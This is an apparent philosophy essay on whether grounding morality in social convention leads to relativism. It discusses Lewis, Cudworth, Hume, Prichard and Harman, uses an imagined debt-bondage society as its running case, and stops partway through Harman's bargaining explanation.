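# Does grounding morality in social convention lead to relativism? The regress problem and the replies to it

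## Convention, justification and relativism: the terms of the dispute

Moral conventionalism is the view that moral norms hold only because a group has adopted them, by explicit or tacit agreement. Moral relativism is the view that moral judgements are true or justified only relative to the standards of some group. Conventionalism seems to lead to relativism because groups agree on different things, and if norms rest only on agreement, it is hard to see how anyone could call another group's norms mistaken. Moral objectivists reject relativism and hold that some moral judgements are true for everyone, and that reasonable, informed people could justifiably accept them.

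The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) finds relativist ideas in the ancient Greek historian Herodotus and the sophist Protagoras. Philosophers gave the subject little sustained attention until the twentieth century, when anthropologists' studies of other cultures increased interest in it. In 1947, while the United Nations was debating universal human rights, the American Anthropological Association declared that moral values are relative to cultures and that nobody can show one culture's values to be better than another's.

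In an imaginary society, a settled code lets creditors hold debtors in bondage until they have worked off what they owe. Everyone there knows the code, and people reproach anyone who helps a debtor escape. A visitor from a country without bondage tells the creditors that they are acting wrongly. If moral norms hold only by agreement, what could make the visitor's judgement true? And what obliges a debtor to follow the code?

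### What a convention is

Drivers on a two-lane road care little which side they use, as long as the others use the same one. David Lewis based his account of convention on cases like this in *Convention* (1969). He called them coordination problems, meaning situations in which people's interests largely coincide and there is more than one way to match their actions that suits them all. His account uses game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) still describes Lewis's account as arguably the received view in philosophy.

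Two drivers, A and B, are approaching each other. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they pass safely and 0 if they meet head-on. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both drivers keep left, they are in equilibrium, meaning that neither could do better by changing sides alone. The same is true if both keep right, and the payoffs are equal in the two cases. A's best choice depends on what A expects B to do. If A thinks that B will keep left with probability p, keeping left has an expected payoff of p and keeping right has one of 1 − p, so A should keep left whenever p is above one half. B makes the same calculation about A.

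What breaks the tie, on Lewis's account, is usually precedent. If people have kept left before, each expects the rest to do so again and keeps left for that reason, which strengthens everybody's expectation for the next time. The practice then sustains itself. Lewis's full definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out, concerns a regularity R in the behaviour of a population in some recurring situation. R is a convention if and only if the following five things are true and are common knowledge (everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on):

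1. All members follow R.
2. Each expects the rest to follow it.
3. Their preferences over the possible combinations of actions are roughly the same.
4. Each prefers that all follow R, so long as no more than one person fails to.
5. There is an alternative, R′, incompatible with R, which each would prefer that all follow, so long as no more than one person failed to.

Lewis later changed "all" to "almost all". The fifth condition captures how conventions are arbitrary, in that keeping to the right would have worked as well.

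The definition does not appeal to policemen, virtue or the memory of a promise to explain why people conform. Lewis notes that drivers face fines for driving on the wrong side of the road, but he thinks the fines make little difference, because they are superfluous when they support the convention and would be outweighed by the wish to avoid a collision if they opposed it.

None of the five conditions includes a claim that people *ought* to conform. Lewis tried to close this gap by arguing that someone who breaks a convention acts against their own preferences and against those of others, who expected them to conform. Other things being equal, one ought to do what satisfies both sets of preferences. Conventions therefore tend to become norms, and people reproach those who break them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on convention, the philosopher Margaret Gilbert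 replied that a tendency to become a norm is not enough to make a convention a norm, since rational people could keep up a Lewisian convention without regarding it as a norm at all. Lewis's argument also relies on a general principle about conduct, that one ought to satisfy one's own and other people's preferences, which he does not derive from the convention itself.

In *Conventions and Moral Norms*, Verbeek (2008) separates two questions about that "ought". One is why an individual should comply with an existing convention, and the other is what justifies the convention itself. A driver in Britain has an excellent reason to keep left, but that reason does not justify Britain's choice of left over right. Verbeek concludes that Lewis's approach answers the question about compliance persuasively but has no real answer to the question about justification. It offers only a causal account of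 why one convention arose rather than another.

Driving is also an unusually favorable example, since nobody loses by the convention. Moral norms matter most where interests conflict, and the bondage code fails Lewis's third and fourth conditions because debtors do not share the creditors' preferences and many would be glad to see the code break down. Verbeek argues that conventions can arise amid conflict too, and adapts a case from David Hume. Two farmers can help each other with the harvest. If both help, each gets 2; if neither does, each gets 1; if only one helps, the helper gets 0 and the other gets 3. In a single season, each does better by refusing, whatever the other does.

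Suppose that after each season there is a probability p that the two farmers will face the same choice again, and that one farmer helps at first and then copies whatever the neighbour did last. A neighbour who always helps can expect a total of 2 + 2p + 2p² + …, or 2/(1 − p). One who always refuses gets 3 the first time and 1 each time after that, for an expected total of 3 + p/(1 − p). Always helping gives the higher total when p is above one half. (Verbeek puts the threshold at one third, but these payoffs give one half.) So a practice of mutual aid can last between people who would each rather receive help than give it.

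Cases like the harvest call for a broader notion than Lewis's. In this broader sense, a convention is a regularity that people in a group follow because the others follow or demand it, and for as long as they do, though a different regularity could have served. Debtors who submit because everyone around them demands it are following a convention, even if they dislike it. Calling an arrangement a convention does not imply that it is fair. Wreen (2018) writes in *What Is Moral Relativism?* that game-theoretic accounts of convention have proved very attractive to moral relativists, including Gilbert Harman.

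### Agreement, tacit agreement and custom

People make an explicit agreement when they tell one another what they will do. They may exchange promises, but Lewis points out that statements of intention are enough. These work even if each person keeps the right to change plans, because each then has an interest in doing what the others have come to expect.

Most social practices did not begin with an explicit agreement. John Locke described such cases as tacit agreement, in which nobody has agreed to anything aloud but matters stand as if they had. It is difficult to say in which respects matters stand that way. Language is the hard case because the first speakers could not have agreed on the meanings of words without already having some meaningful words. Lewis thought that people are tempted to speak of tacit agreement wherever coordination comes about by means other than agreement, and his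 own definition of convention requires no agreement, even a tacit one.

A mere custom, unlike a convention, is something that the members of a group all do for reasons that do not depend on what the others do. Everyone sleeps, for example, but not because other people do. Verbeek imagines people who all go to Grand Central Station when they lose a companion in New York, some because they admire the building and others out of habit. This is a custom rather than a convention because each of them would still go there if the others stopped.

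A practice can change from one of these kinds to another. Lewis describes four campers who keep searching the same ground for firewood and finally agree that each will take a different direction. At first each may feel bound by his word. Over the years they forget the agreement, and a newcomer who never promised anything replaces one of them. Each still takes his own direction, because that way he has the ground to himself. The campers behave as they did before, but while straying in the first year would have broken a promise, it is much less clear what the newcomer would do wrong by straying.

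The claim that a norm holds *only* because people have agreed on it is a strong one. It means that the norm would not exist without the agreement, and that a different agreement would have produced a different norm. The rule to keep left fits this description, but a statute against murder does not obviously fit it. A legislature agreed on the statute, but most people think murder would be wrong without any statute or agreement, and they find it hard to imagine what the alternative convention would be. A thoroughgoing conventionalist has to say that the norm against murder depends on agreement just as the rule of the road does. Verbeek softens this a little by pointing out that societies have differed over whose killing counts as murder, and that some conventions serve everyone worse than others.

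A claim can depend on a convention for its truth without being true only relative to that convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on convention gives the example of owning a house. Social conventions make it the case that a certain person owns a certain house, but one can then hold that the person simply owns it, without adding "relative to these conventions". Moving from conventionalism to relativism therefore requires a further argument.

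### Kinds of relativism

People use the word "relativism" for at least three claims. Descriptive relativism is the factual claim that societies disagree deeply and widely about morality. Moral relativism, as defined above, concerns the standing of moral judgements, not how much they vary. Some people also use the word for a demand for tolerance, the claim that when reasoning cannot settle a moral disagreement, we ought not to interfere with those who act on judgements we reject. None of these claims entails another, as the bondage case can show.

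Suppose that half the world's societies permit debt-bondage and half condemn it. Societies would then be as divided as possible on the question, yet the half that permits bondage may be wrong, perhaps because people there falsely believe that debtors ruin themselves on purpose. Their disagreement also does not settle whether anyone should interfere. Now suppose instead that every society came to permit bondage. Moral relativism could still be true without any disagreement, in which case "bondage is permissible" would hold relative to each society's code and would stop holding wherever a code changed.

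Moral relativism does not entail tolerance either. A neighbouring society's code might require its members to free bondsmen abroad, by force if need be. Relative to that code, interference is right, and a relativist has no standard above all codes by which to object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral relativism notes that the statement that people ought to be tolerant may be true in some societies and false in others. Some studies have found that people who accept relativism are more tolerant on average, but this psychological finding does not show that relativism implies tolerance.

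Tolerance does not depend on relativism. An objectivist can defend it with arguments like those of Locke or John Stuart Mill, and can think slavery wrong everywhere while opposing an invasion to end it. A duty of tolerance could hold even if everyone agreed, though it would then have no occasion to apply.

Moral relativism can be about truth or about justification. A relativist about truth holds that "debt-bondage is wrong" is true relative to the visitor's code and false relative to the creditors', and that it is neither true nor false apart from any code. A relativist about justification makes a claim about people's grounds for their judgements. The weak form of this claim, which nobody disputes, is that people in two societies may have different evidence and so be justified in believing different things. The contested form is that the two societies differ in what they count as a good reason,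 and that there is no rational basis for deciding between their standards. Someone could accept this and still believe that there is one truth about debt-bondage, which one of the societies has no means of reaching.

Relativists must also decide whose standards count. Appraiser relativists apply the standards of the person judging, and agent relativists apply those of the person judged. When the visitor condemns a creditor, the appraiser relativist applies the visitor's code and finds the judgement true, while the agent relativist applies the creditor's code and finds it false. Similarly, if the creditor travels to the visitor's country and condemns a householder there for sheltering a runaway debtor, his judgement is true by his own code and false by the householder's. Under agent relativism, then, people are not judged by foreign standards. Under appraiser relativism, the more common position,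 everyone can go on condemning foreigners and be right by their own standards.

### Where a chain of justification can go

To justify a norm is to give a reason for it, and a critic can always ask for a reason for that reason. In *Infinitism*, Klein describes this pattern for beliefs in general, where someone supports a belief with a reason, supports that reason with another, and then needs a third. This series is the regress of justification. For example, a creditor who is asked why he may hold his debtor may answer that the code permits it. If asked why the code settles the matter, he may say that the members of the society have agreed to it. If asked why their agreement counts, he may say that people ought to keep their agreements, and the critic can ask for a reason for that too.

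The conversation can go three ways. It can continue for ever, with a new reason at every step. It can turn in a circle, if the creditor says that people ought to keep their agreements because the code requires it. Or it can stop at a claim for which he offers no further reason. Philosophers call this Agrippa's trilemma, after an ancient sceptic, and *The Regress Problem* starts from it. An endless series seems to gain nothing, since there is always another reason to find. A circle seems to assume what it was meant to support, and a stopping point looks arbitrary because a critic could stop somewhere else.

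Each position still has defenders. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology* classifies them by the kind of chain they accept. Foundationalists accept a finite chain that ends, so they must explain why its last link needs no support. Coherentists, at least of the simplest kind, accept a chain that loops back on itself. Infinitists accept one that never ends or repeats, a position that few philosophers took seriously before this century. According to *Pyrrhic Pyrrhonism* (2018), Walter Sinnott-Armstrong takes the coherentist position on moral beliefs. He holds that a moral belief is justified by its place in a consistent, connected set of beliefs.

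A regress does not always refute the theory that produces it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* distinguishes theories whose regress is objectionable in itself from theories whose regress merely exposes some other fault. Verbeek gives the example of a convention that requires people to criticise those who break a norm. A further convention might require them to criticise those who fail to criticise, and so on. He thinks it unclear whether this regress is a problem for the conventionalist.

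The chain may be meant to show that someone is entitled to *believe* a norm, or to show what gives the norm its *authority*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Infinite Regress Arguments* makes this distinction in discussing the political philosopher John Rawls, and treats his method of reflective equilibrium as concerning entitlement to believe. A well-connected set of beliefs might entitle the creditor to think that agreements bind without explaining what makes them bind. For agreements, this gap gives rise to a special regress, the regress of authority, because a duty to keep an agreement seems to need a prior duty to keep agreements.

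## How the argument runs from agreement to relativism

The argument from conventionalism to relativism has five steps:

1. A moral norm holds for the members of a society only because they have agreed on it, explicitly or tacitly.
2. Different societies have agreed on different norms, and some of these conflict.
3. Anyone who wants to show that a society's norm is mistaken must appeal to some other norm that holds for its members.
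4. By step 1, the only norms that hold for them are ones they have agreed on.
5. So a norm that they have not agreed on cannot show theirs to be mistaken. An outsider's judgement against them is true or justified, at most, relative to the outsider's own society.

The argument depends mainly on the word "only" in step 1. Without it, morality could be like house ownership, which depends on convention without being relative to it. Foreigners have to respect a local owner's claim because they already accept that people should leave other people's property alone, and the local convention settles whose property the house is. Step 1 rules out this answer for morality because it applies to the shared norm too. If "leave other people's property alone" holds only by agreement, it holds for the foreigners only if they have agreed to it.

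An objectivist therefore has good reason to attack step 1, and one old way to do that is to ask what makes an agreement binding.

### Questioning the bondage code

Suppose a farmer in the imaginary society with debt bondage borrows seed corn after a bad year. The next harvest fails too, and the lender takes him away to spend nine years working off the debt.

The farmer asks why the lender may keep him, and the lender answers that the code allows it. That answer is complete as information about local practice, just as "we drive on the left here" is. The code also gives the farmer a prudent reason to stay, since the neighbours will bring him back if he runs. But he loses that reason on any night when he could escape without being caught, and the lender thinks leaving would still be wrong. So the farmer asks why the code binds him even when he could break it safely.

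The lender says that everyone here has agreed to it. Nobody remembers agreeing, so the agreement must be tacit, and the evidence for it is presumably that the farmer has lived under the code all his life. Hume rejected this kind of inference in *Of the Original Contract* (1748). He argued that staying in a country implies consent to its government only if a person thinks the matter depends on his choice, and people born under a government generally think they owe it allegiance by birth. A poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages also has no free choice to leave. Hume compared inferring his consent to saying that a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's rule because he does not jump into the sea. Hume thought the truest case of tacit consent was a foreigner who settles in a country knowing its laws. Yet people rely less on a settler's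 allegiance than on a native's, which is odd if allegiance comes from consent.

An open agreement might not help the lender either. Suppose the code goes back to a meeting during a famine, when a few families held all the grain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral relativism considers agreements in which a few members of a society have great power over the others, and calls this the most likely situation in the real world. The weaker members may have been prudent to agree, but it is not obvious that their agreement created any genuine authority.

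The lender's case is strongest if the farmer had other offers of seed, understood the terms and shook hands on them. Even then, the farmer can ask why he should keep the agreement now that it no longer suits him. If the lender says that people here have also agreed to keep their agreements, the farmer can ask the same question about that agreement.

### A duty older than the agreement

The English philosopher Ralph Cudworth explained why the lender's last answer fails. *A Treatise concerning Eternal and Immutable Morality*, published in 1731, more than forty years after his death, argues against everyone who thinks decrees or pacts make things just. His opponents include Epicurus, who held that there is no justice or injustice among animals or peoples that make no pacts against harming one another, and Thomas Hobbes, who held that the laws of each state are the only authentic doctrines of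 right and wrong. Cudworth also attacks theologians who thought God's command could make anything right.

Cudworth begins by observing that a law requires people to do something, or threatens to punish them if they don't, but it does not create a duty to obey the lawgiver. Suppose a ruler did issue a law creating that duty. If his subjects already had a duty to obey him, the law would add nothing. If they had no such duty, they would have no duty to obey this law either. The duty to obey is therefore, in his words, "Older than all Laws".

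Cudworth gives the same account of promises. When someone promises to do an otherwise indifferent thing, doing it becomes a duty because natural justice already requires people to keep faith, and the promise brings the act under that requirement. The promiser's "Words and Breath" have no power to make it a duty. An agreement to keep agreements is therefore as useless as a law that commands obedience. It is unnecessary if people already have a duty to keep agreements, and if they have no such duty, they may break this agreement too.

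Cudworth saw further evidence in the fact that commands create duties only when they come from someone with lawful authority, and only within limits. Agreements are similar. If two lenders agree on what the farmer must do, their agreement places no duty on him. Something more than the fact that somebody agreed must therefore distinguish the agreements that bind him from those that do not.

Schroeder (2005), in *Cudworth and Normative Explanations*, points out that the argument has force only against claims about what *explains* our duties. It applies to the claim in step 1, that people have duties *because* they have agreed to something, but not to the weaker claim that they have duties in all and only the cases where they have agreed. If the argument works at all, it also appears to work against any theory that traces every duty to a single source, such as self-interest, good consequences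 or a hypothetical contract. Richard Price, who took up the argument later in the eighteenth century, did use it against many other theories. Schroeder thinks it would be very surprising if it could show so much.

Hume had a narrower target, the doctrine that subjects must obey their government because they have promised to. "But why are we bound to observe our promise?" he asks. He answers that people's dealings with one another, which benefit them greatly, would have no security if they ignored their promises. People also could not live together in a civilised society without laws and magistrates. Since the needs of society explain both duties equally well, deriving obedience from promising adds nothing. Hume contrasts both duties with love of children, gratitude and pity, which people feel by instinct before they think about duty or usefulness. No such instinct supports promise-keeping,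 which people come to regard as a duty when they see what would happen without it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) quotes Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*, where he compares the creation of a duty by a form of words to transubstantiation and argues that promises make no sense before there are human conventions. The entry distinguishes this claim, that promises depend on conventions for their existence, from a second claim, that the convention explains why promises have moral force. A home run could not exist without the rules of baseball, but that does not explain why anyone ought to follow those rules. On theories that make the second claim, each promise creates a duty because of some prior duty to uphold the convention or to treat its other members properly. Hume makes only the first claim. He thinks that people first keep promises out of self-interest and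 later develop a moral sentiment in favour of keeping them.

This ends the series of agreements, because "society could not survive otherwise" is not another agreement. It gives the lender less than he wants, though. His society needs people to keep their word, but it does not obviously need bondage, since a society can enforce debts in other ways. The farmer can also ask why society's needs should outweigh nine years of his life. Hume's answer doesn't help a relativist much either, because he means the needs of any human society, and the general opinion he treats as the only standard for settling moral controversies is that of "all nations and all ages".

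The same difficulty arises with a single promise. Prichard (2002), in *The Obligation to Keep a Promise* (first published in 1949), starts from a paradox. A promise seems to create a duty, yet a person does not seem able to create a duty directly, only by bringing about something else. Lewinsohn (2024), in *The ‘natural unintelligibility’ of normative powers*, quotes Prichard's examples: someone who hurts another person's feelings acquires a duty to soothe them, someone who misleads another acquires a duty to correct the mistake, and a man who becomes a father acquires a duty to feed and educate his children. Someone who promises, by contrast, seems only to make "certain noises".

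Perhaps the duty comes from an expectation that the noises create. The lender expects the farmer to work, and the farmer would wrong him by disappointing him. *H.A. Prichard on promising*, a summary of the essay, reconstructs the objection to this. An irrational expectation creates no duties, so the lender needs a good reason to expect the work. His reason is that the farmer has a duty to do it. But if the duty comes from the expectation, the lender cannot justify the expectation by appealing to the duty.

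Prichard suggested that a particular promise binds because the speaker made an earlier, general promise never to utter the sounds used in promising an action without going on to do it. But if the general promise is itself a promise, something has to explain why it binds, and a still more general promise would only move the question back a step. It is also hard to see how anyone could have made the general promise, since the speaker would have needed words that already counted as promising. According to *H.A. Prichard on promising*, he concluded that there must be something like a general promise, even if it is not really a promise and nobody makes it in language. He offered this as a starting point for further inquiry, and it seems to be no more than that.

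For other duties, Prichard was willing to stop giving reasons much sooner. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Harold Arthur Prichard*, he thought that if someone asks why having borrowed money is a reason to repay it, we can only state the principle that one ought to pay whatever one owes. We can give no further reason, because a properly stated principle "includes its reason". He thought those who still doubt the principle should imagine themselves in the debtor's situation and see whether they feel the obligation. The principle does not imply that a debtor must give up his liberty to settle the debt.

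The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral relativism poses the difficulty as a question for anyone who derives all moral values from agreement: "Must there be a prior agreement to do what we agree to do?" If so, the same question arises about the prior agreement. If not, people's reason for keeping agreements comes from something other than agreement.

A conventionalist may object that this argument treats conventions as promises, when Lewis's drivers never promised anyone that they would keep left. That is true, but the farmer can rephrase his question to ask why he ought to follow a regularity just because other people follow it or demand it. Nothing in Lewis's definition of a convention contains an answer.

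### Where the questions can end

Suppose the lender ends the conversation by saying that people ought to keep their agreements, and means that this norm holds everywhere, whether or not anyone has agreed to it. Then at least one moral norm does not depend on agreement, so Step 1 is false and the argument for relativism fails. Societies still differ, but only as Britain and France differ about which side of the road to drive on. The same norm has different results where people have agreed on different things. Cudworth held this position. He thought that commands and promises make nothing newly just, and only settle what a general duty requires in a particular case.

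(A relativist might say that every society has in fact agreed that people should keep agreements. That would not make the norm universal in the objectivist's sense, because it would lapse in any society that dropped it.)

If the only universal norm is that people ought to keep their agreements, then the farmer ought to stay, because he agreed to, and a visitor who tells him otherwise is mistaken. To condemn bondage, the visitor needs a norm with more content. One is Cudworth's view that commands create duties only in matters that are otherwise indifferent, since the visitor can deny that a man's liberty is indifferent. Another is John Rawls's principle of fairness, which requires people to follow an institution's rules if the institution is just and they have voluntarily accepted its benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on promises explains that Rawls derived the duty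 to keep promises from this principle. An unjust code fails its first condition. But with either norm, the visitor relies on a standard of justice that holds in the bondage society without that society's agreement, and the creditors can fairly ask where it comes from.

The lender might instead go on giving reasons for ever, but on the usual view he would never have justified keeping the farmer. If every moral norm needs such endless support, the visitor has not justified condemning him either. This result is closer to moral scepticism, the view that nobody is ever justified in accepting or rejecting a moral judgement, than to relativism. Infinitists and coherentists would dispute this.

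The lender's remaining option is to stop at the fact that people here agreed, and to hold that this agreement has no further moral justification. The code then has authority wherever people have agreed to it and nowhere else, so the lender's code has none in the visitor's country and the visitor's code has none in the lender's. This view is moral relativism. The regress does not prove it, since the other two outcomes are possible, but it pushes some people towards it. Someone who insists on step 1 cannot accept a universal norm. If they also think that people sometimes have real moral reasons, they cannot accept that nobody ever justifies anything, so they can only stop at the fact of agreement.

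This position may be unstable. "An agreement binds those who make it" looks like a norm for every society, and if it is one, the lender has returned to a universal norm without noticing. A relativist can reply that the sentence explains what it is to have a duty and does not state a further duty. This possibility is close to the gap that Schroeder finds in Cudworth's argument.

Stopping there also makes it harder to see how moral judgements guide action. "Bondage is right for people under this code" is a report about the code, and the visitor can accept it as easily as the lender can. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the relativist reply is that members of the society can tell one another that something is right "for us", and that this does guide action. The reply works well enough for people who count themselves among "us", but it is less clear how such a statement would guide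 a member who rejects the code or someone who belongs to more than one group.

### The dissident

Suppose the lender's daughter begins to say in public that bondage is wrong. If a norm is correct in her society just because people there accept it, she is mistaken, and an opinion poll could prove it. If she later persuades most of her neighbours, her claim becomes true. The first people she persuaded, while she was still in the minority, would have gone from a true belief to a false one.

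This is hard to accept, but relativists can avoid it by distinguishing what people think their code requires from what its fundamental standards imply. Suppose the same society compensates anyone who loses a house in a flood, on the principle that people should not suffer for bad luck. The farmer's harvest also failed through bad luck, so the daughter can argue that bondage violates her society's own principle. She may be right even if everyone else has overlooked it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, relativists can give a similar account of the abolition of slavery in the United States. On this account, people had argued against slavery before the Civil War, and progress came when others accepted the implications of values they already held.

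This is a good reply to the opinion poll, because a whole society can then be wrong about its own morality. According to the entry, however, it probably can't explain every apparent case of moral progress. It also doesn't help a dissident who rejects her society's fundamental standards. If the daughter's society has no principle, about bad luck or anything else, that counts against bondage, she is wrong after all.

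Relativists can also say that the authoritative standards are those that reasonable and well-informed members of the society would accept. Perhaps the creditors approve of bondage only because they believe that failed harvests are always the farmer's fault. In that case the daughter, who knows about the weather, could be right and nearly everyone else wrong. But relativists then need a reason to count only members. If the standard is being reasonable and well informed, the visitor may meet it as well as the lender does. Once every reasonable and well-informed person counts, the view is hard to distinguish from objectivism.

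An appraiser relativist can add that the visitor, who judges by a different code, says something true when he or she says the daughter is right. But this does not help the daughter at home, where the people she needs to persuade can say just as truly that she is wrong.

### Which group counts

So far the lender and his daughter have each belonged to only one society. Suppose the lender also belongs to a religion that orders its followers to release their debtors in the seventh year. The farmer has now worked for seven years. The country's code allows the lender to keep him for two more, but his religion's code requires the lender to let him go.

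Like the lender, most people belong to several groups, defined by such things as culture, religion, territory, ethnicity, race and gender. A relativist could declare that one kind of group counts, for instance the political community. But that choice determines whether the farmer goes free, so it is itself a moral choice, and followers of the religion will contest it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there seems to be no objective way to divide the world into the groups to which moral truth is relative. A norm about which group counts would not solve the problem, because by step 1 that norm would hold only because some group had agreed on it, and the relativist would have to explain why *that* group's agreement counts.

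Looking to fundamental standards may not help, because those of the country and the religion can conflict too. The relativist could accept the conflict and say that the lender faces a genuine moral dilemma, in which keeping the farmer is both right and wrong for him. That is not absurd, and some objectivists also believe in moral dilemmas. But it leaves the lender with no guidance about what to do.

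Some may prefer to make moral truth relative to each individual rather than to a group, a view often called subjectivism. Nobody then has to find the right group, and the daughter is correct by her own standards. But many relativists like their position because it lets morality be more than personal opinion without making it universal, and subjectivists lose that advantage. They also have to explain what authority a person's values have beyond that person's acceptance of them. People sometimes conclude that their own values were mistaken, and they seem to mean more than that their values have changed.

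The trouble over groups is easiest to miss if we picture the world as separate societies, each with its own code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this picture to a Mondrian painting and suggests that real cultures may be more like a Jackson Pollock, with dissent within them and influence between them. Creditors who travel might come home thinking that countries without debt bondage are better in that respect than their own. They would be judging their own country and the others by one standard, and a relativist has to explain either how they can do that or why they are mistaken to try.

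## Accepting relativism: Harman's morality by implicit agreement

The Princeton philosopher Gilbert Harman accepted the conclusion of the argument from agreement to relativism, which most people who respond to the argument want to escape. He held that morality arises when people reach an implicit agreement about how to treat one another, and that saying someone ought to do something makes sense only in relation to such an agreement. *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975; published in Spanish as *Una defensa del relativismo moral*, 2015) sets out this view, which he went on revising for decades.

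Harman compares "wrong" with "large". A dog can be large for a chihuahua but not large for a dog, and it is pointless to ask whether it is large without comparing it to anything. In the same way, an act can be wrong in relation to one agreement but not in relation to another.

Harman's relativism is a claim about what certain sentences mean, not about what people ought to do. Critics often say that relativism refutes itself because "everyone ought to follow their own group's principles" would be a universal principle, but Harman doesn't hold that principle.

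### Inner judgements

The claim covers only what Harman calls inner judgements. These are judgements that someone ought or ought not to have done something, or that it was right or wrong *of them* to do it. He does not extend it to judgements that a person is evil or an institution unjust. In 1975 he also left open whether some moralities are objectively better than others, so this early view is narrower than moral relativism as defined above.

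Harman's best-known case is a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated. The man learned as a child to respect members of "the family" and despise everyone else, and his job is to kill a bank manager, Bernard J. Ortcutt. If we told him that he ought not to, he would only laugh. We can call him a criminal and send the police after him. We can also say that such killings ought not to happen, since that evaluates a state of affairs. But Harman thinks it misuses language to say that it would be wrong of this man to kill Ortcutt, because that implies that our moral considerations carry some weight with him. Harman takes the same view of cannibals who eat the only survivor of a shipwreck, and of beings from outer space who don't care whether they hurt us.

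It also sounds odd, and too weak, to say that Hitler ought not to have ordered the extermination of the Jews. Harman denies that the size of the crime explains this, and compares Hitler with Stalin. An admirer might believe that Stalin foresaw millions of deaths, dreaded them, and went ahead because he thought the alternative was worse. We could easily tell this admirer that Stalin still ought not to have done it. Harman thinks the difference is that the imagined Stalin could be moved by the moral considerations we have in mind, whereas Hitler could not.

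From such cases Harman builds an argument in four steps:

1. Someone who says that a person morally ought to do something implies that the person has reasons to do it, and endorses those reasons.
2. Reasons to act come from a person's own goals, desires and intentions.
3. So the speaker assumes that speaker, audience and agent share certain motivating attitudes.
4. Those attitudes are intentions to keep an agreement, on the understanding that others intend to keep it too.

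Harman writes the moral "ought" as a relation with four terms, Ought(A, D, C, M). It means roughly that, given that agent A has motivating attitudes M, and given considerations C, D is the course that A has the best reasons to take. Every theory needs the term C. A man ought to attend a meeting, considering that he promised to, but he ought to go to a funeral instead, considering that he is the only living relative. The term M makes him a relativist. Speakers usually leave M unstated because everyone present shares it, but they can name a morality they do not share. A spy might tell a friend who has found him out, "As a citizen, you ought to turn me in, but I hope you won't."

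Harman assumes the second step. A Kantian would say that reason alone can move a person to act, so even the hired killer has a reason to spare Ortcutt. Harman says only that he thinks this is mistaken. In his 1978 paper *What Is Moral Relativism?* (Wreen's article has the same title), he also considers William Frankena's suggestion that "reason" is ambiguous. A moral demand may give people a reason to *think* they ought to act without giving them anything that would move them. Harman replies that this is circular, since to think one ought to do something is already to think one has reasons to do it. His reply seems too quick, because a Kantian can agree that the killer has a reason not to kill Ortcutt but deny that the reason has to come from something the killer wants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the link between moral judgement and motivation is controversial,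 and even some relativists, such as David Wong, reject it.

The 1978 paper also extends moral demands beyond the people who accept them, to people who fail to accept them only because they don't know relevant facts, haven't thought something through, or suffer from a defect such as confusion or irrationality. Harman thinks that none of these reasons explains why some professional criminals don't accept the prohibition on killing, and that it therefore does not apply to them.

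Lomasky, in *Harman's Moral Relativism* (1979), attacks the first step. It is senseless to tell a car that it ought not to have hit a pedestrian, because a car cannot respond to reasons. But if someone told the killer that everybody has a job to do and that he ought to get on with his, he would understand and probably agree. Lomasky infers that the opposite advice must make sense too. Harman can answer that "you ought to kill Ortcutt" appeals to the code of the killer's own "family", just as the spy appeals to a citizen's duties.

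Lomasky's other example is harder to answer. A man hates murder but also believes that people must keep their promises, and he knows that the killer has promised to kill Ortcutt. If he wonders what the killer ought to do, we can sensibly tell him, "He ought not to do it," although the killer would ignore this. Lomasky concludes that such judgements sound odd only when we address them to the killer, because saying them to him is useless. Harman's main evidence for the first step is that they sound odd, so this simpler explanation seriously weakens his argument.

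### An agreement in intentions

Harman knew the objection that a duty to keep agreements cannot come from an agreement to keep them. He thinks it seems strong only because people imagine agreement as a ritual, such as a handshake. In his sense, people agree when each intends to follow some plan or set of principles on the understanding that the others intend the same. Someone who intends to do something already has a motive to do it, so people's motive to keep such an agreement needs no further explanation, and no regress of agreements begins.

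This explains why people who have agreed do their part. But the farmer held in debt-bondage asked why he *ought* to stay now that he would rather not. If he no longer intends to follow the code, he no longer agrees to it in Harman's sense, and the lender has lost the basis for saying he ought to stay. Harman stops the regress, but the duty may end as soon as someone stops wanting to do it.

Harman deals with Hume's doubts about tacit consent in a similar way. No one needs to say when people agreed, because they go on agreeing for as long as they have the intentions. Those who lack the intentions are outside the agreement, and in extreme cases they are outlaws or enemies, although the agreement may limit what members can do to them. He counts habits and dispositions as intentions, so a debtor who has always obeyed the code without thinking about it has agreed, but one who stays only because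 the neighbours would drag him back has not. It is therefore not wrong of the second debtor to run away, at least in relation to the bondage code.

People find it hard to say what they agreed to, which may seem strange if they did agree. Harman points to acrobats and orchestras, whose members can tell when someone has broken their shared understanding even though they can't write it down. He later compared moralities with games. Boghossian quotes that passage in *Establishing Moral Norms by Convention* (2022) while defending Harman against the charge that people would need moral concepts before they could set up a moral convention.

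### Why harming is worse than not helping

Harman offers the fourth step of his argument as a hypothesis and supports it by showing what it explains. Most people think that a doctor must not cut up one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others, even though doctors have a duty to help as many patients as they can. The duty not to harm is stricter than the duty to help. This is puzzling if morality comes from sympathy, since five deaths are worse than one.

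Harman's explanation is that the rich and strong bargained implicitly with the poor and weak, and still do. Each side forms intentions that depend on what the other will do, and adjusts them over time. Everyone gains if nobody harms anybody. But the rich would have to give most of the help and get little back, so they resist a strong duty to help, and the two sides settle on a weaker one.

To illustrate the bargain, these invented figures show what each rule would be worth to a rich household and a poor one, compared with having no rules.

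| | Rich household | Poor household |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule against harm** | +8 | +8 |
| **Strict duty to help** | −9 | +9 |
| **Both together** | −1 | +17 |

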